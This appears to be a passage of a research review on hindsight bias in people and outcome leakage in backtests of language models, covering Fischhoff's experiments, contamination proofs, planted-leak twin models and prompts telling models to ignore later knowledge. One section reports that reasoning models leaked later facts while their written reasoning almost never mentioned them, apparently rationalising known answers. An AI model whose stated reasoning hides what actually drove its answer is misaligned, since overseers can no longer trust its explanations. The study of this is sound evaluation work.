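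Giving an outcome a higher probability in hindsight can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red and two blue, putting each one back, so the estimated chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate should rise above 50%, because the draw is evidence about the mix. Fischhoff's students might likewise have learned something about colonial wars from the result.

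Two further experiments tested this explanation. Fischhoff gave 80 students the passages with a reported outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their answers could be checked against those of the earlier students, who really had not known. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8. He then asked 94 others to guess the answers of students who had read no report, and the gain was 8.7 points. In a later essay, *Hindsight bias*, he describes separating the bias from genuine learning as his contribution.

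The last experiment is relevant to getting a human baseline for a backtest. Asking today's experts what an expert in June 2015 would have said will not provide one, because they are likely to credit that expert with some of what they have learned since.

People misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Up to six months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

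### Judging the results of research

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied something closer to research judgment in 1977. In three experiments, they asked people how predictable scientific results were, and compared those who knew the results with those who did not. People who knew the results tended to believe they had known all along what the experiments would find. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, which involved 608 people and again found the bias.

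Hindsight bias probably affects both predicting a result and choosing which question to study, though predicting is the narrower skill. Slovic and Fischhoff's results suggest that testers who limit a benchmark to foreseeable outcomes, as in ForeSci, will judge too many outcomes foreseeable. The model then loses marks for missing developments that nobody could reasonably have expected.

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and undervalue a model's correct predictions, because a surprising finding may seem easy to predict once the reader knows it. A recorded baseline, such as the predictions of people who had not seen the result, guards against both mistakes.

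### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.39. This means that the average answers of people who knew the outcome and people who did not differed by 0.39 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than a person who does not in about 61% of random pairs, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

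In an earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a similar average effect, a correlation of 0.17 (equivalent to a d of about 0.35), which they called small. They estimated that the bias would change nobody's decision in some conditions and might change the decisions of up to 7–27% of people in others. They also found that the size of the bias depended on how familiar people were with the task.

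Even a small bias matters in a backtest because it pushes every tester in the same direction. Averaging the opinions of ten testers removes much of their random disagreement but leaves the shared error.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.60. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, published their plan in advance and also failed to reproduce the effect. The bias is probably real, given around a hundred other studies, but its average size may be smaller than the reviews suggest if researchers were more likely to publish positive results.

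### Attempts to reduce it

Warnings about hindsight bias do not seem to reduce it. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976), Fischhoff used general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. One group saw the correct answers and said how they would have responded without them. On 19 of 25 questions, they said they would have been more confident in the correct answer than people who had not seen it actually were. Neither urging people to think harder nor explaining the bias and how to avoid it made an appreciable difference in these experiments.

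Fischhoff suggested that people ask themselves whether they would have believed the opposite answer if someone had given it to them, but he admitted that he had no evidence that this worked. Slovic and Fischhoff found some in the 1977 experiments, where making people consider how the research could otherwise have turned out reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

A tester could use the same technique before deciding that paper A's success was foreseeable. Working only from the June 2015 archive, the tester would write down the best reasons to expect paper B to win. If those reasons are about as good as the reasons for A, the winner was probably hard to predict.

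### What diplomats and historians thought important

These experiments show that people overestimate how predictable the past was, but the experiments don't show how predictable it actually was. Measuring that requires judgments of importance recorded at the time and a later assessment to compare them with. Both exist for American diplomacy in the 1970s.

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even an "ideal chronicler" who knew everything about the present could not tell which events would prove historic, because that depends on events still to come. *Automating History's First Draft* (Scientific American, 2019) describes how the historian Matthew Connelly, the social scientist Duncan Watts and their colleagues tested this idea in a study for *Nature Human Behaviour*, using almost two million declassified State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades after the cables were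 written, government historians chose 1,723 of them, about 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy.

Connelly and Watts's team gave each cable a score for its importance at the time, based on 22 features such as its secrecy and whether the sender had marked it for the president's attention. The historians were later more likely to choose the highest-scored cables than the lowest-scored ones, but only by four percentage points.

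About 4% of the cables that had seemed most important to diplomats entered the record, compared with less than 0.1% of cables on average. Diplomats did recognise importance, since these cables were more than 40 times as likely as the average to be included, although historians passed over most of them.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the text and features of the cables from 1973 to 1978, then tested it on the 321,654 cables from 1979. Historians had chosen 168 of the 1979 cables.

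| | Importance score from the time | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged as important | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged cables that historians chose | 17 | 27 |
| Share of flagged cables that historians chose | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Chosen cables missed | 151 | 141 |

The results depended heavily on how many unimportant cables the test included. The importance score reached an F1 of 0.86 when the test had equal numbers of chosen cables and others, but only 0.05 when it included all the cables. The drop has the same cause as the one in the invented example of 1,000 research directions.

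When the researchers adjusted the classifier to make a shortlist, it discarded 96% of the cables and kept 80% of those that historians chose. Neither method had found every cable whose importance was predictable. The two had only three correct choices in common, so together they found 41 of the 168.

The importance of some documents probably could not be seen when they were written. The classifier gave one of its lowest scores to a routine-looking, unclassified cable about a review of the policy against hiring gay people. Historians now see the cable as part of the history of gay rights. Like the method for making graphitic oxide, it became significant because of later events.

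The classifier's score may even be too high. It learned from historians' choices about the cables of 1973 to 1978, and the historians had not yet made those choices in 1979. They knew how the following decades went, so their choices may have taught the classifier which countries would matter later, which is the leak through labels described earlier. The classifier ranked a cable reporting that Saddam Hussein was firmly in control of Iraq in the top 0.03%, mainly because of its subject.

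However, some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been reasonable choices. Historians had no reason to print every cable about the same negotiation, and 83 of the classifier's 173 wrong choices concerned the same subjects as its right ones. The sociologist Emily Erikson also pointed out that a few historians made the selection, so the label partly reflects their taste.

### Hindsight in people and leakage in models

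Knowing an outcome makes the past look predictable to people and models. Suppose a forecaster gave the students' average probabilities for a British victory, which is what happened. The forecaster's Brier score on that question would be 0.44 without the outcome report and 0.18 with it. A tester who saw only the 0.18 would conclude that the forecaster understood the passage well.

Instructions to ignore the outcome also fail with both people and language models. Fischhoff's students still showed most of the hindsight effect when they tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports a similar failure in language models.

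Hindsight bias arises differently in people and language models. Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately fit a reported outcome into everything else they know about the event, and cannot easily undo this. Alternatively, he suggests, people reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the other ways events could have gone, just as solving a maze backwards hides the wrong turns. Wasserman and colleagues (1991) found that the bias disappeared when the account mentioned a chance event, presumably because chance could have led to either result. A language model picks up the outcome in pretraining, from later text that treats paper A as important, and has no need to make sense of it as people do.

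*Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* offers a closer human parallel to the indirect leakage that Zhang and Stadie describe in models. It builds on work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), who found that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned the true values only for other items in the same domain. Participants also made better estimates for new items.

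Fischhoff could find people who did not know the outcome because he chose obscure events. Testers cannot do the same with famous AI papers, because every current model knows about them. The problem comes partly from the subject, since an expert who can judge a 2015 computer vision abstract has usually heard of the famous papers too.

Fischhoff assigned people to groups at random, so he could measure the effect directly by comparing two groups that differed only in what they had read. Testers can measure the effect of leaked documents in a similar way, by running the same model with and without them, as El Lahib and colleagues did. But they cannot remove pretraining from a finished model, and because of the recency effect, comparing the model's scores from before and after its cutoff does not replace a control group.

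#### Where the analogy fails

The students raised their estimates for whichever outcome they read, even though three-quarters of the reports were false. Hindsight bias is an error in judging how foreseeable something was, and people can make it even when what they have learned is false. Leakage mostly gives a model true information, which makes its answers more accurate. A model could therefore have leaked knowledge without hindsight bias if it knew that paper A won but correctly judged that a reader in 2015 would have thought the contest was even.

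A tester could repeat Fischhoff's experiment on a language model by adding a true or false outcome to the prompt. That would show how the model responds to an outcome it has just read, but not how much it learned about outcomes in pretraining.

The size of the hindsight effect in people is also a poor guide to leakage in models. Only 2.1% of the students who had read a report of an outcome gave that outcome a probability of 100%, whereas a model that remembers what happened to paper A can give the answer.

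Models are easier to study than people in one respect. A researcher cannot return to their state of mind in June 2015, but a developer who has kept a model trained on data up to 2021 can run it today, and it will contain no more information about later events than it did then.

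## Proofs and planted-leak experiments on pretraining

Testers rarely have a copy of a model from before it was pretrained on post-cutoff text, so they have to estimate how much that text raised its score. Zhang and Stadie proved that this estimate cannot be made from the scores alone. They also planted leaks in their own models to find out which other methods work.

### How the answer gets in without the question

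*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned, by giving them a few solved examples and a test question and letting them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question and then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. The paper reports that the model reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, and in one case copied a typo.

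Researchers could catch this leak because they had a text to match. A backtest usually has no such text, because nobody asked whether paper A or paper B would matter more before the tester did. The answer leaks instead by the indirect route described earlier, through text written between the as-of date and the training cutoff, which Zhang and Stadie call bridge data. If the method in paper A worked well, that success led to the paper's 140 citations, and also to textbooks that teach the method, software that includes it and job advertisements that list it as a skill. A model trained on these texts learns that the method became standard, even if it never saw a citation count.

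### Skill, the recency effect and leakage

Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into skill, a recency effect and leakage. Skill is what the test is supposed to measure. The recency effect arises because the training data cover recent periods more densely and because the model's knowledge goes out of date after the cutoff. Leakage is information about the outcome itself.

They write this as an equation for the model's average loss, here the Brier score:

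m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

Here x is the difficulty of a question, judged for example by what a crowd of forecasters predicted at the time. The gap g is the time from the training cutoff to the day the answer became known, and is negative if the answer came before the cutoff. The observed loss is m. The honest loss, m₀, is what the same model would have scored using only legitimate information. The model's skill sets the general level of m₀, and the recency effect makes it vary with g. L is the reduction in loss due to leakage.

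Zhang and Stadie assume only that leakage does not raise the average loss and that leakage is zero for answers that became known after the cutoff. They aim to estimate the average of L over the questions whose answers became known before the cutoff, which they call the inflation. Adding the inflation to the measured loss gives a leakage-adjusted score.

### Why the usual check fails

Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), for example, found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions resolved before their cutoffs, and attributed the difference to contamination.

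Zhang and Stadie tried this kind of check on five flagship models that could not have seen the answers. For each model, they kept only ForecastBench questions resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff, split them at the middle date, and compared how far the model's Brier score beat the crowd's in each half. All five should have passed, but GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 did significantly better on the earlier half, with gaps of 0.044 to 0.061. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of 0.017.

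The documented cutoffs might have been wrong, in which case some models had seen the answers. To test this, Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on the same short period, March to July 2026. Every gap became insignificant, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. They argue that a model with an understated cutoff would have stood out from the others. The large gaps seem to have come from the longer periods that the other four models had been tested on. Changes in the questions or in the crowd's accuracy, rather than the recency effect, may explain some of the difference, but none of these is leakage.

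The direction of such drift also varies. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) scored two GPT-5.6 models on datasets that span many years. As the data became more recent, their scores fell on SCIDOCA and rose on StreamingQA. Falling scores can look like leakage, while rising scores can hide it.

### The proof that scores are not enough

Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on questions resolved before its cutoff and 0.20 on those resolved after it. At least three explanations fit:

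| Explanation | Honest loss before the cutoff | Leakage | Observed loss before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knew the earlier period better | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The model was equally good in both periods | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The earlier questions were harder for it | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Zhang and Stadie prove that this ambiguity is general. For questions before the cutoff, any honest loss between the observed loss and 1, the worst possible Brier score, satisfies their assumptions and matches the data exactly if the difference is attributed to leakage. In this example, the observed loss is 0.15, so the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions would measure the observed loss more precisely but would not narrow that range.

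The top of the range is unrealistic, because an honest loss of 1 means being certain and wrong every time. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. If the honest model would have done at least that well, the inflation here is at most 0.10. This extra assumption may be false for an overconfident model, and Zhang and Stadie found Qwen3.5's raw probabilities to be severely overconfident.

The proof also means that equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage. Siu and colleagues' drug-target models scored about the same on both sides of their cutoffs, which is weaker evidence against leakage than it first appears. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* reports a similar result but concludes that the comparison cannot put a limit on the amount of contamination. GPT-4.1 had a correct prediction among its top five in 74.4% of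 the earlier cases and 72.8% of the later ones, but the uncertainty range for the difference was −5.3 to +8.5 points, and the two groups contained different numbers of papers.

### How much a partial leak is worth

A model does not need to remember an answer to benefit from a leak. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull on the honest forecast towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w) × P_hon + w × Y

P_hon is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome (1 or 0), and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for complete memorisation. The error that remains is P − Y = (1 − w)(P_hon − Y). Squaring it gives the new Brier score, (1 − w)² × b₀, where b₀ is the Brier score of the honest forecast. The leakage on that question is the difference:

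L = b₀ − (1 − w)² × b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w)

Take an honest forecast of 0.3 for an event that happened. Its Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

| Pull (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Pulling a prediction halfway to the memorised outcome gives three-quarters of the gain from full memorisation, because halving the error cuts the squared error to a quarter.

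Accuracy, by contrast, doesn't change until the forecast crosses 0.5, when the model's yes-or-no verdict goes from wrong to right. That takes a pull of about 0.29 here (0.2 ÷ 0.7), but would take only 0.09 if the honest forecast were 0.45. Even a faint memory of a paper's reputation can therefore decide the close calls in a test that counts only right and wrong choices between two papers.

Under the formula, leakage is largest where the honest forecast was badly wrong. If an event happens, perfect memory of it improves the score by only 0.01 when the honest forecast was 0.9 (b₀ = 0.01), but by 0.49 when the forecast was 0.3. Research breakthroughs are therefore especially prone to leakage, because few people expected them and later texts discuss them at length.

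The formula assumes that leaked information always helps, but *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study in which anonymising news headlines improved stock trades based on GPT's reading of them, even for the period GPT's training data covered. The model's associations with the companies apparently interfered with its reading more than any memory of the outcomes helped.

### Two ways to measure the leak

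Zhang and Stadie's proof shows that a tester needs information from outside the backtest. They propose two sources, the training cutoff date and a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

#### A jump at the cutoff

A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, but its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If its loss is 0.16 on questions resolved just before the cutoff and 0.20 on questions resolved just after it, the jump of 0.04 is leakage. This method, which economists call regression discontinuity, needs many dated questions on both sides of the cutoff, an accurate cutoff date and no other abrupt change at that date.

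Cutoffs are often blurred. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated facts and found several partial cutoffs within a single model, since different phases of training add knowledge up to different dates. Some declared cutoffs differed by months or years from the ones it detected. This can shrink or shift the jump. The jump can also shrink because little text about the last weeks before the cutoff has reached the training data yet, or because a result that came after the cutoff was already obvious before it. A small jump therefore does not rule out heavy leakage on older questions.

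#### A clean control model

The other method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the model with a control whose training ended before any of the outcomes were known. Suppose the tested model's loss rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.23 on the same questions. The control cannot have trained on the outcomes, so its rise of 0.04 comes from the change in the questions and the recency effect. The remaining 0.02 of the tested model's 0.06 rise comes from leakage, so its adjusted loss on the earlier questions is 0.17.

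The control can be weaker overall, but without leakage its performance has to change over time in the same way as the tested model's. An old, weak model may hardly respond to the timing of a question, in which case the method counts the stronger model's recency effect as leakage. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's training ended. If GPT-4o pulls ahead there, the cause could be leakage or its more recent knowledge. A control that loses more accuracy over time than the tested model hides leakage.

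Good controls are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models on 11 benchmarks, and for 9 of the benchmarks, no model was clean, meaning that its cutoff came before the benchmark's release. Among 69 models in a larger collection, the clean ones were few, old and weak, and the estimated effect of contamination on one mathematics benchmark changed sign depending on the averaging method. The estimate was stable and positive only for a benchmark released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, where clean and exposed models had similar ability.

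A family of models that differ only in their cutoffs would be close to ideal. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes such a family, with one model for each year. The resulting trades had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.65 when the model with the latest cutoff scored headlines from all years, and 3.20 when a model whose training ended the year before scored each year's headlines.

### Planting a leak on purpose

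To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie needed models with known leakage. They first reanalysed Hubble, a public set of models whose developers had inserted benchmark questions and answers into the pretraining data a known number of times. In an 8-billion-parameter model, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point compared with a matching model trained without the inserted items. Sixteen copies raised it by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

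Hubble's questions have no dates, so Zhang and Stadie also made their own twins from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. They trained two copies of the model further on the same 95 million tokens of general text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One twin's documents stated how each question turned out, and the other twin got the same documents with the outcomes removed. Zhang and Stadie checked that a separate model could answer the questions from the first set of documents but not from the second. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 document copies.

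The leaked twin's advantage in Brier score grew with each increase in the number of leaked copies, from about 0.01 for one copy to about 0.04 for sixteen and 0.063 for sixty-four. On questions with no planted documents, the two twins did equally well. The clean twin also improved on the original model, by 0.036 on the questions with planted topics. This legitimate gain from fresher knowledge was nearly as large as the gain from sixteen leaked copies.

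#### How well the formula held up

Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into fifths by how badly the clean twin did on them. With 64 copies, the inflation was 0.010 for the easiest fifth and 0.128 for the hardest. The formula predicted the inflation to within the margin of error in four of five groups at 16 copies and in three of five at 64. It overestimated the inflation for the hardest questions, where the pull was 0.16, compared with about 0.5 on the easier ones.

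Sorting by the clean twin's errors can exaggerate this pattern, because some questions are in the hardest group only through bad luck. Zhang and Stadie therefore also sorted the questions into thirds by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. For these thirds, the formula predicted inflation of 0.054, 0.069 and 0.127 at 64 copies, but they observed 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053. They interpret the formula as an upper bound for hard questions. Leakage may therefore not concentrate on questions that looked hard in advance.

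#### How well the jump method held up

The jump at the planted cutoff was 0.052 for the leaked twin and 0.012 for the clean one. There was no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. The method found the leak at the right date but estimated about twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question.

Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which led the leaked twin to lean towards "no" on every question. This did little harm before the cutoff, when most answers were "no", but it raised the twin's loss by 0.028 afterwards, when 36% were "yes". The jump method cannot distinguish a model that does too well before the cutoff from one that does too badly after it. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump in a real model as the total effect of contamination.

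### Testing what a model recalls

A tester can also question the model directly to check what it has memorized. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, with "don't know" as a third option. In July 2020, Kodak's shares soared after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given the company's name and the next day's date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

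Gao and colleagues define a model's lookahead propensity as the probability it assigns to "up" plus the probability it assigns to "down". The average was well above zero for the years in the training data and fell almost to zero after the December 2023 cutoff. When the model forecast returns from news headlines, an increase of one standard deviation in lookahead propensity strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%.

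This link disappeared after the cutoff, as we would expect if leakage caused it. But the model recalled almost nothing from that period, so its recall varied little and any link would have been hard to detect. The days it recalls best may also have the clearest headlines, which would make them easier to forecast even without leakage.

The method is hard to apply to papers because a paper's title reveals its topic, which a model could use to judge the paper fairly, whereas a company's name and a date reveal nothing about that day's news. Using a preprint's number and date would avoid this problem, but a model may know a paper well without knowing its number.

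Zhang and Stadie suggest another test, in which the tester puts the same question to the model in several wordings and averages the forecasts. If leakage pulls the forecast only part of the way towards the outcome, the forecast is not extreme enough, so outcomes tend to be even higher than high forecasts and even lower than low ones. In a well-calibrated model, this correlation between the forecast and its remaining error indicates leakage. The correlation disappears when the model has memorised the answer completely, because no error remains. Overconfidence produces the opposite pattern, so the tester has to correct for it first. On real questions, the result depended on which correction Zhang and Stadie used, and they treat it as suggestive only.

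Their earlier paper, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), examines the reasons a model gives for its forecast and estimates how much each claim from after the as-of date influenced the answer. This can reveal which facts leaked, but only if the model states them.

### What the methods found in frontier models

Zhang and Stadie next compared the scores of five models on 265 questions resolved before July 2025 and 1,207 resolved later, using GPT-5 as the control. They chose GPT-5 before seeing any results because its pattern of scores on later questions was closest to that of their main target, Qwen3.5.

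| Model | Gap in score, before minus after | Gap after subtracting the control's | Smallest leak the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly above zero. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used a poor control, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3.5's adjusted gap rose as expected, to 0.055, but was still not significant.

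These results do not show that the models are free of leakage. Sixteen planted documents per question inflated the twin's score by about 0.04, which is less than any of these tests could reliably detect. The adjusted gaps for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5 overcorrected. The training data of Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M3 probably extend past July 2025, so leakage spread evenly over both periods would cancel out.

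Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5. For this test they had a better reference, forecasts that earlier OpenAI models submitted to ForecastBench before the questions resolved, so the forecasts could not contain leaks. Relative to these forecasts, GPT-5.5's score jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and jumps at dates without a cutoff reached 0.048, so the estimate is rough. With models from other companies as controls, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. Those models' training ended in January 2026, so they may have learned many of the same outcomes, in which case subtracting their scores would have removed part of the leak.

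To check that the method can find known contamination, they also applied it to LiveCodeBench, which dates each programming problem by its contest. GPT-4o's success rate was 9 percentage points higher just before its cutoff than just after it, relative to control models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher, although this result became marginal when they compared problems of equal difficulty. Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates they tried.

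### When the outcome is a paper's reception

These methods suit yes-or-no questions that resolve on a single day, but a paper's importance is a matter of degree and takes years to emerge.

Graded outcomes are the smaller problem, because the proof and both measurement methods apply to any score with a fixed maximum, including pairwise accuracy. The formula for partial leaks also holds for squared errors on a graded scale. Suppose a model without the leak would place a paper at the 40th percentile of citations, and the paper ends up at the 95th. The squared error is 0.55² = 0.3025. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 67.5, again removes 75% of the squared error.

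But the leak pulls the forecast towards the paper's reputation at the training cutoff, which may differ from the final outcome. In the earlier example of a label that flips, paper A had 70 citations after four years and B had 50, but by year ten B led by 170 to 100. A model with a training cutoff in year four would have learned to rate A higher. This would help it on a test with a five-year label and hurt it on one with a ten-year label. Both measurement methods detect only the net effect, so helpful and harmful leaks could cancel and make the backtest look clean.

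Slow outcomes also make the jump method unusable. Suppose a model's training data end in April 2026 and the label is a paper's citation count after one year. A paper from March 2025 gets its label just before the cutoff, and the training data may cover all twelve months of its reception. A paper from May 2025 gets its label just after the cutoff, but the data still cover about eleven months. The model has nearly the same advantage on both papers, so its loss would hardly change at the cutoff even if both leaked heavily.

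The control method can still work, but not for the newest models, because it needs papers that were published after the tested model's cutoff and already have labels. In October 2026, papers from after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff are at most a little over five months old, so none has a one-year label. GPT-5, whose training ended in September 2024, could be tested on papers up to two years old, but the control would need an even earlier cutoff, before any of the papers in the test were published. Testers would also lack the crowd forecasts that Zhang and Stadie used to adjust for difficulty. Peer reviewers' scores, where conferences publish them, might work instead.

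Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*. They had current models and GPT-2, from 2019, rate the same texts about healthcare companies, then compared the ratings with the companies' returns over the next one, three and twelve months. At one and three months, the current models had a negligible advantage over GPT-2 before their cutoffs, and it did not shrink afterwards. A control as weak as GPT-2 would tend to exaggerate leakage, so this is fairly good evidence that there was little. At twelve months, the shortest label horizon that PRESCIENCE uses for citations, Fu and colleagues could not determine whether hindsight had contributed.

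## Experiments that ask a model to forget

Zhang and Stadie estimate how much later knowledge has raised a model's score. Other researchers have tried to stop a model from using that knowledge without training a new one from scratch. They have told models to ignore everything after a date, hidden the names that trigger a memory, subtracted the effect of memory from the answer, and trained models to forget particular results.

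### Pretended and true ignorance

The easiest method is to instruct the model to use only knowledge from before a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* calls this simulated ignorance and compares it with the true ignorance of a model whose training ended before the outcome. If the instruction worked, a model would forecast equally hard questions equally well in both conditions.

The researchers gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus. Roughly 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers. The rest had resolved after the latest cutoff. The models answered with and without an instruction to treat 1 January 2023 as their knowledge cutoff.

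The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups of questions. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that heavily reported outcomes, such as elections, are harder to suppress. If so, the reception of famous papers would be the hardest to suppress.

The earlier questions were only slightly easier for people. Metaculus forecasters' predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. Those model scores probably come from runs without the instruction, because the gaps with it were between 0.064 and 0.097. Even these smaller gaps are at least five times the human gap.

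The researchers expected written reasoning to help, since a model that writes out its steps might detect its own use of a forbidden fact, but once the instruction was in place, asking for reasoning made little difference. The three reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, did worse than the other six. Their gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the others, when the models answered directly, and 0.097 compared with 0.067 when they were asked to reason first. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, a slightly higher share than for the other models.

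A tester therefore cannot detect this leakage by reading a model's reasoning. The researchers think reinforcement learning rewards both tidy reasoning and correct answers, so models learn to justify an answer they already have. They did not test this explanation, and they studied only three reasoning models, so the difference may come from other features of those models.

### Changing an answer without forgetting

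An earlier study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), found that reasoning models were better at obeying a cutoff. It used three kinds of question and counted a success when the model moved to the answer that fitted the earlier date:

| What the model had to ignore | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Who is president of the United States | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | "TikTok" as an app | 70.0% |
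| An event that affects the answer but that the question does not mention | The pandemic, when asked the year of the Tokyo Olympics | 19.2% |

With a cutoff in 2018, the right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, the scheduled year. On questions of this kind, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded about 20% of the time or less. The two studies probably reached different results because they used different tasks. The Olympics question requires a model to ignore a single event, which a reasoning model can identify, whereas a forecast can draw on many weak associations that the model cannot list.

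A model can also change its answer without forgetting anything. It can answer 2020 because it knows that 2021 was the surprise. If a tester told it to judge papers A and B as of June 2015, it could use its knowledge of A's success to guess what a reader at the time would have thought. It might even overdo the pretending and pick B, and the test would then measure acting more than research judgment.

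*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved the instruction by having the model restate its cutoff in one short sentence and then recall relevant facts with their years. On questions about unmentioned events, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to think step by step lowered its accuracy to 25.1%, perhaps because the steps brought up later facts.

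They also asked Llama 3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The new prompt raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer under a cutoff was always no, so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%.

Telling a model to ignore everything after a date assumes that it knows the order of events. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, first checked that GPT-4.1 knew the year of each event in a set, then asked it to sort them. It sorted five events perfectly in 45% of trials, ten events in 10%, and twenty in none. GPT-5 made no mistakes at medium or high reasoning effort. Even so, GPT-5.1 was among the nine models that leaked later knowledge under simulated ignorance.

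### Training a model to check dates

The wording of the instruction also matters, which suggests that models have no stable notion of a cutoff. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found less leakage when the prompt said to use only information from before a date than when it said to imagine that today was that date. Putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after.

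They then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, to check answers against a cutoff. For each question, a stronger model wrote critiques of possible answers, naming any fact from after the cutoff and judging whether the answer was admissible. The small models learned to write such critiques. When they later answered questions themselves, their average leakage fell by 41.89 and 37.79 percentage points, respectively.

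This could help with summaries written from a past standpoint, but it does not suit a test of foresight. When a question asks for a prediction, Ding and colleagues count an answer as leaked if it matches the real outcome, so a correct forecast counts as a leak. They also measure what the model states, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* shows that later knowledge can improve a forecast without appearing in the text.

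### Hiding names and dates

A tester can remove the details that identify a case instead of instructing the model to forget. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman report that hiding company names in news headlines can remove look-ahead leakage, but that models can still identify the companies in long documents.

A model can identify a scientific abstract from its content alone. Suppose a 2017 abstract proposes a translation system that relies entirely on attention instead of the usual recurrent network. A current model would recognise the Transformer, the design behind most language models today, even if the title, authors, date and system name were removed. Removing the idea as well would leave nothing to judge, so masking is more useful for details around a paper, such as its authors and venue.

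### Subtracting the memory

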